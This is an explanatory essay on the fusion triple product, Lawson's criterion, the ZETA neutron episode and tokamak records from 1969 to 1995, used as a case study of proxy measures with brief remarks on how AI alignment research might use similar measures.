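# The fusion triple product and gain factors as proxy measures of progress, and the question of similar measures for AI alignment

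## What a fusion power plant has to do, and what a proxy measure is

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one, and it powers the Sun and other stars. The products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass becomes energy. Since the 1940s physicists have tried to control fusion on Earth and make electricity from the heat. They have produced fusion reactions in many machines, but no power plant runs on fusion yet. Meanwhile, researchers have judged their machines by intermediate quantities. The most famous is the triple product, which is the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and by the time it keeps its heat. Others, called gains, are ratios of energy out to energy in. These numbers have improved greatly while a power plant is still a long way off, so the history of fusion is a good place to ask how much an intermediate measure is worth.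 Researchers in AI alignment, a much younger field, have begun to ask the same question about their own measures.

### The fuel

Most researchers plan to use a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, as fuel, mainly because it reaches fusion conditions at lower temperatures than the alternatives. An ordinary hydrogen nucleus is a single proton, while a deuterium nucleus also has one neutron and a tritium nucleus has two. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they form a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, and emit a neutron. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), which is less than three trillionths of a joule, so a plant would need about 350 billion billion reactions a second to produce a gigawatt of heat. Even so, one gram of the fuel releases about as much energy as 2,400 gallons of oil, according to the US Department of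 Energy's *DOE Explains...Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Fuel*.

The helium nucleus takes 3.5 MeV of the total and the neutron takes the other 14.1 MeV, and a power plant needs both. The helium nucleus carries an electric charge, so it tends to stay among the fuel particles, collide with them and keep them hot. If this heating alone keeps the fuel hot enough, the fuel has reached ignition. Laser researchers also use "ignition" for a shot that yields more fusion energy than the laser delivered. The neutron has no charge, so it flies out of the fuel and heats the surrounding material. It carries four-fifths of the energy and would supply most of the heat a plant uses to make electricity. US ITER's *Fusion Basics* (2023), a primer from the American office of the international ITER project in France, describes the usual scheme, in which a generator turns the heat into electricity.

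The neutrons are also needed to make tritium. Deuterium is plentiful, at about one in every 6,500 hydrogen atoms in seawater, but tritium decays with a half-life of 12 years and hardly exists in nature. Neutrons can produce tritium by striking lithium, so a deuterium–tritium plant would have to surround its fuel with lithium and breed tritium as fast as it burns it. This task is separate from getting the fuel to fuse.

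### Temperature, density and energy confinement time

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so two of them fuse only if they collide fast enough to overcome the repulsion. Particles move faster in a hotter gas. For deuterium and tritium, the temperature usually cited is about 100 million degrees Celsius, which according to US ITER is more than six times the temperature inside the Sun. At such temperatures light atoms lose their electrons, and the gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of free electrons and bare nuclei, or ions. Fusion researchers usually state a plasma's temperature as an energy in thousands of electronvolts (keV), roughly that of a typical particle in it. One keV corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees, so 100 million degrees is a little under 9 keV. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021), a survey of fusion experiments since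 the 1950s, gives 10 to 20 keV as the range that magnetic machines aim for.

Two nuclei that collide with about 0.02 MeV each release 440 times their combined energy if they fuse. But most collisions only deflect the nuclei, so the fuel has to stay hot through many collisions before enough pairs have fused to release as much energy as the heating used. The number of pairs that fuse in that time depends partly on density, the number of fuel particles per cubic metre, because nuclei meet more often in a denser plasma.

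It also depends on how well the plasma keeps its heat. The measure of this is the energy confinement time, which is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which it loses heat. A plasma that contains 10 megajoules and loses heat at 10 megawatts has an energy confinement time of one second. In a steady plasma the heating power equals the losses, so experimenters can divide the heat content by the heating power instead of measuring the losses directly. If the plasma is still warming up, they first subtract the power that goes into the warming, as in the formula in FusionWiki's *Energy confinement time*. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Ignition conditions* describes the energy confinement time as a measure of thermal insulation. It gives a requirement of about two seconds for a magnetic plasma at 100 million degrees with about 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, which is some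 250,000 times thinner than air.

### Two ways of holding the fuel

Magnetic confinement holds a thin plasma for seconds or longer. No solid wall can contain matter at 100 million degrees, but electrons and ions carry charge, so a magnetic field makes them spiral along its field lines and drift only slowly across them. The leading design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped device in which large coils and a current through the plasma together produce the field. Because the device is a ring, particles can travel around it without reaching an end. The current also heats the plasma, but less effectively as the temperature rises, because a hotter plasma has less electrical resistance. Operators add more heat by firing in beams of fast neutral atoms, which cross the field freely and share their energy in collisions, or by sending in radio waves tuned to the motion of the particles.

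In such a machine, the pulse length and the energy confinement time are different things, and confusing them makes results look far better than they are. *Confinement time*, a glossary entry from the European research consortium EUROfusion, warns against this mistake. It gives a typical time of about a second for JET, the large European tokamak in England, and an expected time of about four seconds for ITER. However, the entry defines confinement time by how long particles stay in the plasma, while the triple product uses how long heat stays. Pulses can last much longer. 帅 and 褚 (2026), in *EAST建成运行20周年 等离子体运行次数超过16万次*, report a high-confinement pulse of 1,066 seconds at EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The heating systems replace the plasma's heat many times during such a pulse. Wurzel and Hsu caution that advocates of a particular machine sometimes use the pulse length in place of the energy confinement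 time. If a plasma keeps its heat for one second, using a pulse length of 1,066 seconds instead would inflate the triple product about a thousandfold.

Inertial confinement crushes a pellet of fuel and relies on the fuel burning before it can fly apart. The method is named for the fuel's own inertia, which is all that holds it together. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), run by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, 192 laser beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule about 2 millimetres across that contains frozen deuterium and tritium. As the surface flies outward, the recoil drives the rest inward. The laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) gives a pressure of 500 billion atmospheres in the core. Fusion starts there, and if the shot succeeds, the helium nuclei it produces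 heat the colder fuel around the core, so the burn spreads outward. The peak of the implosion lasts about 100 trillionths of a second, according to the laboratory's *Nuclear diagnostics help pave the way to ignition on NIF*. Each shot destroys its target. In a variant called direct drive, the lasers strike the capsule itself.

The same calculation covers both methods. At a given temperature, the quantity that matters is the Lawson parameter, which is the density multiplied by the energy confinement time or, for a pellet, by the duration of the pulse. It is named after the British engineer John Lawson, who worked out in 1955 what a useful fusion reactor would need. Lecture slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory give round numbers for each method. A magnetic plasma with 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre has to last about 10 seconds, and a crushed pellet with 10³² has to last about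 a hundred-billionth of a second. The pellet is a trillion times denser and lasts a trillionth of the time, so the product is the same. Researchers can therefore compare a ring-shaped machine the size of a house with a pellet the size of a peppercorn and say which is closer to working as a source of energy.

### Scientific gain and the payoff

Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the plasma or the target. In April 2025, NIF's lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to a target that released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13. A gain of 1 is scientific breakeven. Only one machine in the world has passed that point, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak.

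The phrase "net fusion energy" in that title is easy to misread. Scientific gain is the ratio of fusion energy to the heat or light that reaches the fuel. It excludes the electricity that the lasers, magnets and heating systems use and the energy lost in turning heat into electricity. A machine can therefore have a high scientific gain while using far more electricity than it could produce. Stricter measures of gain include both the electricity used and the conversion losses.

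The goal is a plant that sells electricity at a competitive price. A machine that produced more electricity than it used could still fall short because it cost too much to build, stood idle too often for repairs, or failed to breed enough tritium to refuel itself. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important lines of progress, alongside economics and social acceptance, and they doubt that the approaches with the best physics results will necessarily reach the market first. Most private fusion companies have picked approaches with weaker physics results to date because they expect those approaches to lead to cheaper or more acceptable plants. Their choices may well fail, but they show that people with money at stake do not treat physics results as a ranking of future power plants. Livermore described the practical use of laser fusion for energy as "still years away" in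 the same article that reported the gain of 4.13.

### Proxy measures, and why funders want them

A proxy measure is a quantity that people track in place of the result they want, because they can measure it sooner. For example, doctors track blood pressure because they want to prevent strokes and heart attacks. A reading takes a minute, while finding out whether a patient has a stroke may take decades, and lower blood pressure generally goes with fewer strokes. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it changes with the result, and that relationship can be strong over one range and weak over another.

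A proxy can offer a threshold to reach and a trend to follow. Fusion has an unusually good threshold because the condition for ignition follows from an energy balance, in which the fuel must gain at least as much heat from its own helium nuclei as it loses. Anyone can calculate the required density, temperature and confinement time without building a machine that comes near them. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) recommends the triple product for following the trend because it is a single number that researchers can compare across experiments and over time. The paper's chart plots record values by date, with horizontal lines for the values that correspond to particular gains, so a reader can see how fast each type of machine has improved and how far it still has to go.

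Many proxies supply only a trend or only a threshold. A test score may rise every year although nobody knows what score would be enough, so people can say that this year's result beats last year's but not whether the work is nearly done. Another proxy may have a pass mark but no way to measure partial progress, so people cannot tell whether they are getting closer to it.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers want this to hold for systems much more capable than today's, and in situations nobody has tested.

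In both fusion and AI alignment, government agencies and investors have to decide every few years whether to keep funding the research and which of several rival approaches to back, long before the final result is known. An intermediate measure gives them something to base those decisions on, and it gives researchers a way to show that their last grant achieved something. In fusion, for example, Wurzel and Hsu's survey of experiments grew out of a free website that Wurzel had set up largely for private investors, and they updated the survey after requests from researchers and investors. By then Hsu worked for an investment firm, Lowercarbon Capital.

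Alignment funders have another reason to want early measures. The systems they worry about most do not exist yet, and if a method fails on such a system, they may find out too late for the discovery to be much use. They therefore need a proxy more than a fusion investor, who risks losing money and time, but this need also gives them a motive to accept a poor one. Researchers who depend on the next grant have a motive to report the most flattering number, so it matters that the fusion survey takes its values, with few exceptions, from peer-reviewed publications and explains how each was derived.

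## 1955 to 1968: Lawson's criterion and the first machines

### Why an engineer at Harwell did the sum

Some of the physicists who started British fusion research after the Second World War made confident estimates from very little evidence. George Paget Thomson, a professor at Imperial College London, filed a secret patent in 1946 for a ring-shaped fusion machine. By 1947 the design was 4 metres across, and he calculated that it would take in 1,900 kilowatts and put out 9,000. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) finds many unjustified assumptions in the design. Thomson's first version had relied on coils wound around the ring. In March 1946 the physicist Rudolf Peierls pointed out that drifting electrons would cancel the coils' magnetic field near the centre of the plasma. Thomson accepted this and proposed to drive a current through the plasma instead. The current's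 magnetic field squeezes the plasma inwards, which is called the pinch effect. The main British machines of the 1950s depended on this effect.

Peter Thonemann worked on pinches at Oxford and then, from the end of 1950, at Harwell, the government's atomic research establishment. John Lawson joined his group in 1951. Lawson had a degree in mechanical sciences and had spent the war working on microwave technology. He did the calculation because he found Thonemann "so enthusiastic and so unrealistic" that he wanted to work out the requirements for himself, according to a quote in his obituary on the website of PPPL, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory.

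Most of the ideas behind Lawson's criterion already existed. Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, later recalled that a group at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had discussed controlled fusion in 1946. By his account, they knew that deuterium–tritium fuel would need a temperature of a few keV and that they had to count radiation as a loss. Hendry and Lawson suspect that Teller made the discussion sound clearer than it was, since he was claiming priority. Still, physicists in Britain were also estimating radiation losses by 1947. Lawson combined the gains and losses in one energy balance and worked out how hot and dense a plasma had to be, and for how long.

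Lawson finished his calculation in 1955, while Harwell was keeping its fusion experiments secret. The secrecy rules dated from November 1950, a few months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, Harwell's head of theoretical physics, for spying. The official reason was that a fusion machine might emit enough neutrons to turn uranium into plutonium for bombs. Lawson's calculation did not describe a machine, and he published it in 1957 in the *Proceedings of the Physical Society*. He presented it to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September of that year, at the urging of Harwell's director, John Cockcroft.

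Accounts differ on whether the calculation was ever secret. Wurzel and Hsu write that the authorities declassified it in 1957, while Lawson remembered that only the experiments were classified. Lawson also mistakenly remembered his talk as the first public statement about fusion. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had spoken in Britain about Soviet fusion experiments in 1956. Time's *Soviet-Controlled Fusion* reported that speech and complained that the American and British programmes still shared almost nothing with industry.

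### The temperature at which fuel can heat itself

Lawson considered two idealised reactors. In the first, a steady plasma traps the helium nuclei it produces, and they keep it hot. He assumed a perfect container, so no heat leaks out through the plasma's edge. The plasma still loses energy because electrons emit X-rays, called bremsstrahlung, when they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape. If the helium nuclei supply less heat than the X-rays carry away, the plasma cools, however good the container.

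Take a cubic metre of plasma with *n* fuel nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The number of possible pairs is *n*/2 times *n*/2, or *n*²/4. Multiplying this by the reactivity, written ⟨σv⟩, gives the number of reactions per second. The reactivity measures how readily the nuclei fuse, and it depends only on the temperature. Each reaction releases an energy *E* of 17.6 MeV, and the helium nucleus keeps a fraction *f* of it, about 0.2. So, for each cubic metre:

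heating by helium nuclei = *f* × *n*² × ⟨σv⟩ × *E* / 4

The X-ray loss also depends on encounters between particles, in this case electrons and nuclei, so it too grows with the square of the density. It rises with the square root of the temperature *T*:

radiation loss = *C* × *n*² × √*T*

*C* is a known constant, 5.34 × 10⁻³⁷ if the temperature is in keV and the loss in watts. For the plasma to heat itself, the first quantity must be at least as large as the second. Both contain *n*², which cancels, and this leaves a condition on temperature alone:

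*f* × ⟨σv⟩ × *E* / 4 ≥ *C* × √*T*

Self-heating equals radiation loss at 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees, which physicists call the ideal ignition temperature. (QED Fusion's *Fusion Pioneer John Lawson Passes, Age 84* (2008) rounds it to about 5 keV.) Below this temperature, radiation loss is always larger. Above it, self-heating is larger and the gap widens quickly, because between 4.3 and 26 keV the reactivity grows by a factor of about 70 and the radiation loss by a factor of only about 2.5.

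Magnetic machines use thin plasmas because a denser plasma at the same temperature pushes outwards harder, and magnets can hold only so much pressure. Popular accounts sometimes get this wrong. *Lawson's magic formula* (Dooley, 2013), an article for the ITER project, says the plasmas are thin because bremsstrahlung takes over at high density. But bremsstrahlung and the plasma's self-heating both scale with *n*², so at a given temperature a denser plasma increases both in the same proportion.

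### The density–time product

Lawson's second reactor works in pulses. An outside source heats the plasma to a temperature *T* and keeps it there for a time *τ*. All the fusion products escape, including the helium nuclei, so the outside source must also replace the energy lost as radiation throughout the pulse. Lawson asks how much fusion energy comes out for each unit of energy put in.

The energy put in has two parts. Heating the plasma in the first place takes 3*nT* per cubic metre, because each particle carries an average energy of 1.5*T* and there are *n* nuclei and *n* electrons. Replacing the radiation takes the loss rate from before multiplied by *τ*. The energy that comes out is the fusion power, *n*²⟨σv⟩*E*/4, also multiplied by *τ*. Now divide the output by the input, and then divide the top and the bottom of the fraction by *n*²*τ*:

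gain = (⟨σv⟩ × *E* / 4) / (*C* × √*T* + 3*T* / *nτ*)

Density and duration appear in the formula only as their product *nτ*, the Lawson parameter, and everything else is a constant or depends on temperature. This makes it possible to compare a thin magnetic plasma with a crushed pellet. The gain here is now called fuel gain, because it counts only the heat that the fuel absorbs.

Lawson also stated the result as a requirement that the plasma last long enough for a certain small fraction of its fuel to burn. Heating a deuterium nucleus, a tritium nucleus and their two electrons to 26 keV takes about 156 keV. If the two nuclei fuse, they release 17,600 keV, over a hundred times as much. So for a gain of 2, only about one pair in 55 has to fuse before the pulse ends.

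Lawson regarded 2 as the minimum gain for a useful system. If an operator puts 100 units of energy into a pulse with a gain of 2, fusion releases 200 units. The original 100 units also come out as heat, partly as radiation and partly when the plasma cools, so the total is 300. A conventional power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, which gives about 100 units, just enough to run the next pulse. The station would therefore need a gain above 2 to have any electricity left to sell.

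At the best temperature, a gain of 2 requires a Lawson parameter of about 6 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre. Physics Today's *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* (1984) gives the same value, 6 × 10¹³ seconds per cubic centimetre in older units, as Lawson's minimum for net power. Lawson noted that the requirement falls in proportion to the share of the plasma's heat that the operator can recover in a useful form at the end of each pulse, so recovering half the heat would halve the time needed.

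### Adding heat leaks and self-heating

Lawson assumed perfect insulation in both of his reactors, but in a real plasma heat also travels from the hot centre to the edge and escapes. Physicists now usually include this loss in "Lawson's criterion", along with the heating by helium nuclei that Lawson left out of his pulsed reactor. The rate of loss depends on the energy confinement time, *τ*ᴇ. A plasma containing 3*nT* of heat per cubic metre loses 3*nT*/*τ*ᴇ per cubic metre every second.

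In a steady plasma the power going in equals the power going out. The outside heating plus the heating by helium nuclei must equal the radiation plus the leak. The outside heating is the fusion power divided by the fuel gain *Q*, because that is how the gain is defined. Putting these into the balance and solving for the density multiplied by the energy confinement time gives

*nτ*ᴇ = 3*T* / [(*f* + 1/*Q*) × ⟨σv⟩ × *E* / 4 − *C* × √*T*]

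The temperature and the gain determine how good the confinement has to be. At ignition there is no outside heating, so *Q* is infinite and 1/*Q* is zero. The denominator is then self-heating minus radiation, which is zero at 4.3 keV, so ignition at that temperature would need perfect insulation, as in Lawson's first case. At higher temperatures the required confinement falls steeply to a minimum near 26 keV, then rises again.

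For example, a plasma at 26 keV with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre contains about 1.25 megajoules of heat per cubic metre. Fusion produces about 4.1 megawatts in each cubic metre, of which the helium nuclei carry 0.81, and radiation removes 0.03. That leaves 0.78 megawatts to replace the heat that leaks out. The plasma stays hot if it takes at least 1.25/0.78 = 1.6 seconds to lose its heat, so the Lawson parameter at ignition is 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A fuel gain of 1, where the outside heating equals the fusion power, requires only a quarter of a second.

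In a short pulse, both the pulse duration *τ* and the energy confinement time *τ*ᴇ matter. Wurzel and Hsu combine them as *τ* × *τ*ᴇ / (*τ* + *τ*ᴇ), so the smaller one has more effect on the result. A plasma that lasts one second and has an energy confinement time of one second has an effective time of half a second.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives the energy confinement time that a plasma must reach, but Lawson did not discuss how to reach it. In 1955 nobody could have calculated how well a given machine would confine a plasma, so experimenters had to build the machine to find out. Hendry and Lawson write that real plasmas were so complicated, and so poorly understood, that theorists could contribute little to the British programme in the first half of the 1950s.

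The calculation also assumes clean fuel at a uniform temperature, with nuclei and electrons equally hot. Real plasmas are hotter in the middle than at the edge, which raises the peak values they need at most temperatures. Impurities matter more, because the radiation a nucleus causes is proportional to the square of its charge. An oxygen nucleus has eight times the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so it causes 64 times as much radiation. One oxygen nucleus for every hundred fuel nuclei would increase the radiation loss by about three-quarters.

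The container is an obvious source of impurities, so the wall material affects the plasma. By 1951 Alan Ware and a colleague at Imperial College had driven 72,000 amps through a ring of quartz, and some of the quartz had vaporised. Thonemann's group concluded that quartz was unlikely to survive in a reactor, because the plasma would break it down and atoms from the wall would get into the fuel. Lawson's balance leaves out both the wall's ability to withstand years of neutron bombardment and the supply of tritium.

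The calculation also leaves out cost. The one-third efficiency is the only feature of a power station it includes. A plant with a gain slightly above 2 would use nearly all its electricity to run itself, leaving its owners little to sell to pay for the building.

### ZETA and the wrong neutrons

Harwell's experiments were improving quickly when Lawson did his calculation, but they were still far from meeting his conditions. In 1953 the engineer Bob Carruthers had switched to driving the plasma with a single pulse of current from a transformer, which produced pinches lasting up to 100 microseconds. At a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, typical of the group's plans, such a pinch would have a Lawson parameter of at most 10¹⁶, about 6,000 times below the minimum for net power. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the plasma kept its heat for the whole pulse.

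The group's next step was ZETA, a pinch machine with a ring-shaped tube a metre wide. It was the largest fusion machine in the world when it started up in August 1957, and its plasmas lasted for milliseconds. Harwell filled it with deuterium, which fuses and gives off neutrons but needs much higher temperatures than a deuterium-tritium mixture to produce useful energy. Within weeks ZETA was emitting about a million neutrons per pulse. Light from the plasma suggested a temperature between 1 and 5 million degrees, at which fusion in a hot gas would produce about that many neutrons.

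The government had been cautious about fusion. According to Hansard (1957), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister Reginald Maudling said in February 1957 that the work was still in the laboratory stage. In November he told the Commons that the neutrons "probably" came from thermonuclear reactions, meaning fusion caused by heat, but that many major problems remained (Hansard 1957). The press was less cautious. When Harwell held a press conference in January 1958, the French newspaper *Le Monde* saw a first step towards harnessing thermonuclear energy, according to ITER's *Sixty years ago*. Time's *Toward H Power* reported that Cockcroft was "90% certain" that at least some of the neutrons were thermonuclear. Thonemann, whom Lawson had found unrealistic, would not commit himself.

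Thonemann was right to be cautious. The American physicist Lyman Spitzer worked out that ZETA could not have heated its plasma to 5 million degrees in the time available. Better measurements then showed that the plasma was cooler than the team had thought. Later in 1958 Harwell's new director, Basil Schonland, announced that the neutrons had not come from uniformly hot fuel. According to Time, they apparently came from a few fast nuclei striking slow ones. Instabilities in the plasma had accelerated the fast nuclei.

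The source of the neutrons matters because fast nuclei passing through a cooler plasma lose their energy in ordinary collisions much sooner than they fuse, so scaling up that process would mostly produce more waste heat. The neutron count was a proxy measure, and it failed because two processes can raise it and only one of them leads towards a power plant.

Lawson's result would have tempered the excitement even if the neutrons had been thermonuclear. Five million degrees is about 0.43 keV, a tenth of the ideal ignition temperature for the easiest fuel, which ZETA was not using. In 1957 ZETA had a triple product of about 9 × 10¹⁴ keV s per cubic metre. Ignition in deuterium–tritium fuel takes at least 2.9 × 10²¹, by Wurzel and Hsu's calculation for a uniform plasma. ZETA was therefore more than three million times short, which newspaper readers could not have learned from the neutrons. It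 was at least 70 times too cold, and the rest of the gap, a factor of tens of thousands, came from density and confinement.

### What Washington expected in 1966

Researchers became more careful about dates, though they did not conclude that fusion was hopeless. *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research* (Bishop, Dean and Post, 2011) reprints a report that the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sent to Congress in June 1966. By then, researchers were using the Lawson criterion to explain their field to politicians. The AEC put the required product of density and confinement time at 3 × 10¹⁴ s/cm³, or 3 × 10²⁰ s/m³. This is nearly double the 1.6 × 10²⁰ worked out above, mainly because the AEC assumed a cooler plasma, at around 100 million degrees. The AEC also measured confinement time by how long ions stay in the plasma, whereas the modern formula uses how long heat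 stays.

The AEC used the criterion to lay out two kinds of reactor. One would hold a thin plasma, of about 10²⁰ ions per cubic metre, for more than a second and produce a few megawatts per cubic metre. The other would hold a plasma at least a hundred times denser for about a hundredth of a second and release about 10,000 megawatts per cubic metre in bursts. The AEC preferred the thin plasma if physicists could keep it stable, and held the dense one in reserve. It listed the toroidal pinch, ZETA's type, under neither kind. It called the pinch "hopelessly unstable" and said that researchers had dropped it, although it had once taken up a large share of the world's fusion effort.

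Stability was the main worry. A plasma can bulge out of its magnetic field as a whole, or develop small waves that shake particles loose, and in either case it escapes much faster than simple theory predicts. In 1961 Soviet physicists had shown that a plasma does not bulge out if it sits in a dip in the magnetic field, with a stronger field on every side. The AEC reported that this worked in straight machines with open ends. In a closed ring no coils can produce such a dip everywhere, so designers would have to settle for a field that rose outwards on average. The problem of small waves remained unsolved. The AEC expected that physicists would only need to weaken the instabilities enough, not eliminate every one.

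The report was optimistic about everything else. Experimenters could already heat plasmas to thermonuclear temperatures, and the AEC judged that some of the hardest technology was complete. If someone could confine a dense, hot plasma stably, the means of producing one would already exist. Breeding tritium from lithium looked feasible "both technically and economically". The AEC said that nobody could predict a date for a power plant, since the last stage would depend on economics and politics. It had "virtually no doubt" that fusion power would come one day if it was proved scientifically feasible.

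## 1969 to 1997: the triple product's rise and the first measured gains

When the AEC reported to Congress in 1966, nobody knew how to keep a hot plasma stable in a closed ring. Two years later Soviet physicists announced that electrons in T-3, a tokamak in Moscow, had reached 1 keV. A British team confirmed the result with a laser, and laboratories across the industrial world turned to tokamaks. Between 1969 and 1995 the record triple product in a tokamak rose about 39,000-fold. In the 1990s two tokamaks ran on deuterium and tritium, which let physicists measure a substantial gain instead of estimating one.

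### Why researchers multiplied in the temperature

Lawson's two requirements are a temperature and a minimum for density multiplied by time. Researchers who work with magnets usually multiply all three quantities together, because density times temperature gives the plasma's pressure, which the magnets limit. In a clean plasma with equal numbers of nuclei and electrons, all at temperature *T*, the pressure is

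*p* = 2*nT*

The triple product *nTτ*ᴇ is therefore half the pressure multiplied by the energy confinement time.

A magnetic field exerts a pressure that grows with the square of the field's strength. At 3.5 tesla, the field listed for JET on Wurzel's website, Fusion Energy Base, in *JET (Joint European Torus)*, this pressure is about 48 atmospheres. The plasma's pressure can reach only a small fraction of that before the plasma becomes unstable, as Lister and Weisen (2005) explain in *What will we learn from ITER?*. In JET's best shot of 1997, the pressure at the centre of the plasma was about 2.4 atmospheres, a twentieth of the field's pressure.

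At a fixed pressure, an operator can choose between a hot, thin plasma and a cooler, denser one. Fusion power per cubic metre is proportional to *n*²⟨σv⟩, and at a fixed pressure the density *n* is proportional to *p*/*T*. This gives

fusion power per cubic metre ∝ *p*² × ⟨σv⟩ / *T*²

The reactivity ⟨σv⟩ keeps rising until about 60 keV. But at a fixed pressure, a hotter plasma has to be less dense, so fusion power varies as ⟨σv⟩/*T*² and peaks at about 14 keV. At 43 keV, which one tokamak reached in 1995, the same pressure produces a little over a third as much fusion power as at 14 keV.

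Multiplying the requirement for *nτ*ᴇ by *T* gives the requirement for the triple product:

*nTτ*ᴇ = 3*T*² / [(*f* + 1/*Q*) × ⟨σv⟩ × *E* / 4 − *C* × √*T*]

*Q* is the fuel gain, *f* is the helium nuclei's share of the fusion energy *E*, and *C* is the constant for radiation losses. For deuterium–tritium fuel in a uniform plasma, the required triple product is lowest at 14 keV. Wurzel and Hsu calculate 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV s per cubic metre for a fuel gain of 1 and 2.9 × 10²¹ for ignition. Expressed as pressure multiplied by energy confinement time, ignition takes about 9 atmosphere-seconds, for example a plasma at 3 atmospheres with a confinement time of 3 seconds.

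Ignition requires a Lawson parameter of about 2.1 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre at 14 keV and only 1.6 × 10²⁰ at 26 keV. But the triple product needed for ignition is lower at 14 keV, at 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre compared with 4.2 × 10²¹ at 26 keV. For the same energy confinement time, magnets would therefore have to hold about 30% less pressure at 14 keV.

One drawback of the triple product is that density and time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for a low temperature. A uniform plasma at 14 keV with a triple product of 2.9 × 10²¹ ignites, but one at 4 keV with the same triple product does not, because it is below the ideal ignition temperature. Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to check the temperature behind any announced triple product.

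### The tokamak records

Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables list the temperature, density and energy confinement time for each record. Multiplying the three gives the following series, which uses the ion temperature and density at the centre of the plasma.

| Year | Tokamak | Temperature (keV) | Density (10¹⁹ per m³) | Energy confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s per m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
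| 1969 | T-3, Moscow | 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1971 | ST, Princeton | 0.5 | 4 | 0.0034 | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1972 | ST, Princeton | 0.4 | 6 | 0.01 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 0.95 | 7.1 | 0.019 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1976 | PLT, Princeton | 1.54 | 5.2 | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A, MIT | 0.8 | 150 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, MIT | 1.5 | 150 | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
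| 1991 | JET, England | 18.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, Princeton | 43 | 6.6 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The record doubled every 1.7 years on average over the whole period. It doubled every 1.2 years until 1984 and every 4 years from 1984 to 1995. The slowdown began around 1978, about 17 years before the records stopped. The record doubled in less than a year, on average, up to Alcator A in 1978, and then every 2.6 years up to Alcator C. Between JET's record in November 1991 and TFTR's in February 1995, it rose by only 30%.

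Alcator A and Alcator C set records with very dense, fairly cool plasmas. In 1984 Physics Today announced in a headline that Alcator C had exceeded the Lawson criterion. Its Lawson parameter, 7.8 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre, did exceed Lawson's minimum of about 6 × 10¹⁹ for net power, but the plasma was at 1.5 keV, where deuterium and tritium fuse thousands of times less readily than at 14 keV. A uniform deuterium-tritium plasma with Alcator C's values would have had a fuel gain of about 0.005. Wurzel and Hsu now prefer the plural, Lawson "criteria", because the temperature is a separate requirement.

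The record triple product rose after 1984 because plasmas got hotter. TFTR's record plasma was 29 times hotter than Alcator C's but had only 1/23 of its density. It kept its heat about five times longer, but its Lawson parameter was less than a quarter of Alcator C's. Most of this heating was real progress, since a plasma at 1.5 keV is useless as a source of energy. But above about 14 keV, raising the temperature increases the triple product faster than it helps fusion.

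### Size, field and heating

Lister and Weisen describe an early theory of heat loss that considered only collisions between particles and the shapes of their orbits. The theory underestimated most of the losses by a factor of 10 to 100, because small-scale turbulence carries most of the heat out of a tokamak. In 2005 physicists still could not calculate these losses from first principles, so they measured energy confinement times in many tokamaks, fitted formulas to the results, and used the formulas to predict how a larger machine would perform.

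Larger machines do better under these formulas. Heat has farther to travel to the edge of a bigger plasma, and the time it takes grows roughly with the square of the distance, so doubling the radius of the plasma's cross-section should keep heat in about four times longer. A larger plasma can also carry more current before it becomes unstable, and more current improves confinement. T-1, the first tokamak, had a plasma of 0.4 cubic metres, according to ITER's *60 years of progress*. JET's was at least 90 cubic metres, calculated from its dimensions. T-3 kept its heat for 0.003 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for JET in 1991.

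A stronger field also lets a plasma carry more current and hold more pressure, so a small machine with powerful magnets can compete with a much larger one. Alcator A's record shot used a field of 8.7 tesla, which exerts about six times the pressure of JET's field. Its plasma was over 30 times denser than JET's in 1991. Alcator C used pellets of frozen fuel to raise the density inside its plasma.

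Higher temperatures required more external heating. According to Lister and Weisen, the power that heating systems delivered to tokamaks grew from about 10 kilowatts to 20 megawatts. These systems came into extensive use on the medium-sized machines of the 1980s, according to ITER's history.

In 1982 physicists at ASDEX, a German tokamak, found that a plasma can switch to a state, now known as the high-confinement mode, in which it keeps its heat much better. *Fusion*, an article about JET by Pitts, Buttery and Pinches, describes how this works in machines that use extra coils to steer escaping particles towards a target away from the main plasma. A thin insulating layer forms near the plasma's edge, and the pressure rises steeply across it. When the pressure gradient becomes too steep, the edge throws out bursts of particles and energy that could wear away the walls of a power plant too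 quickly.

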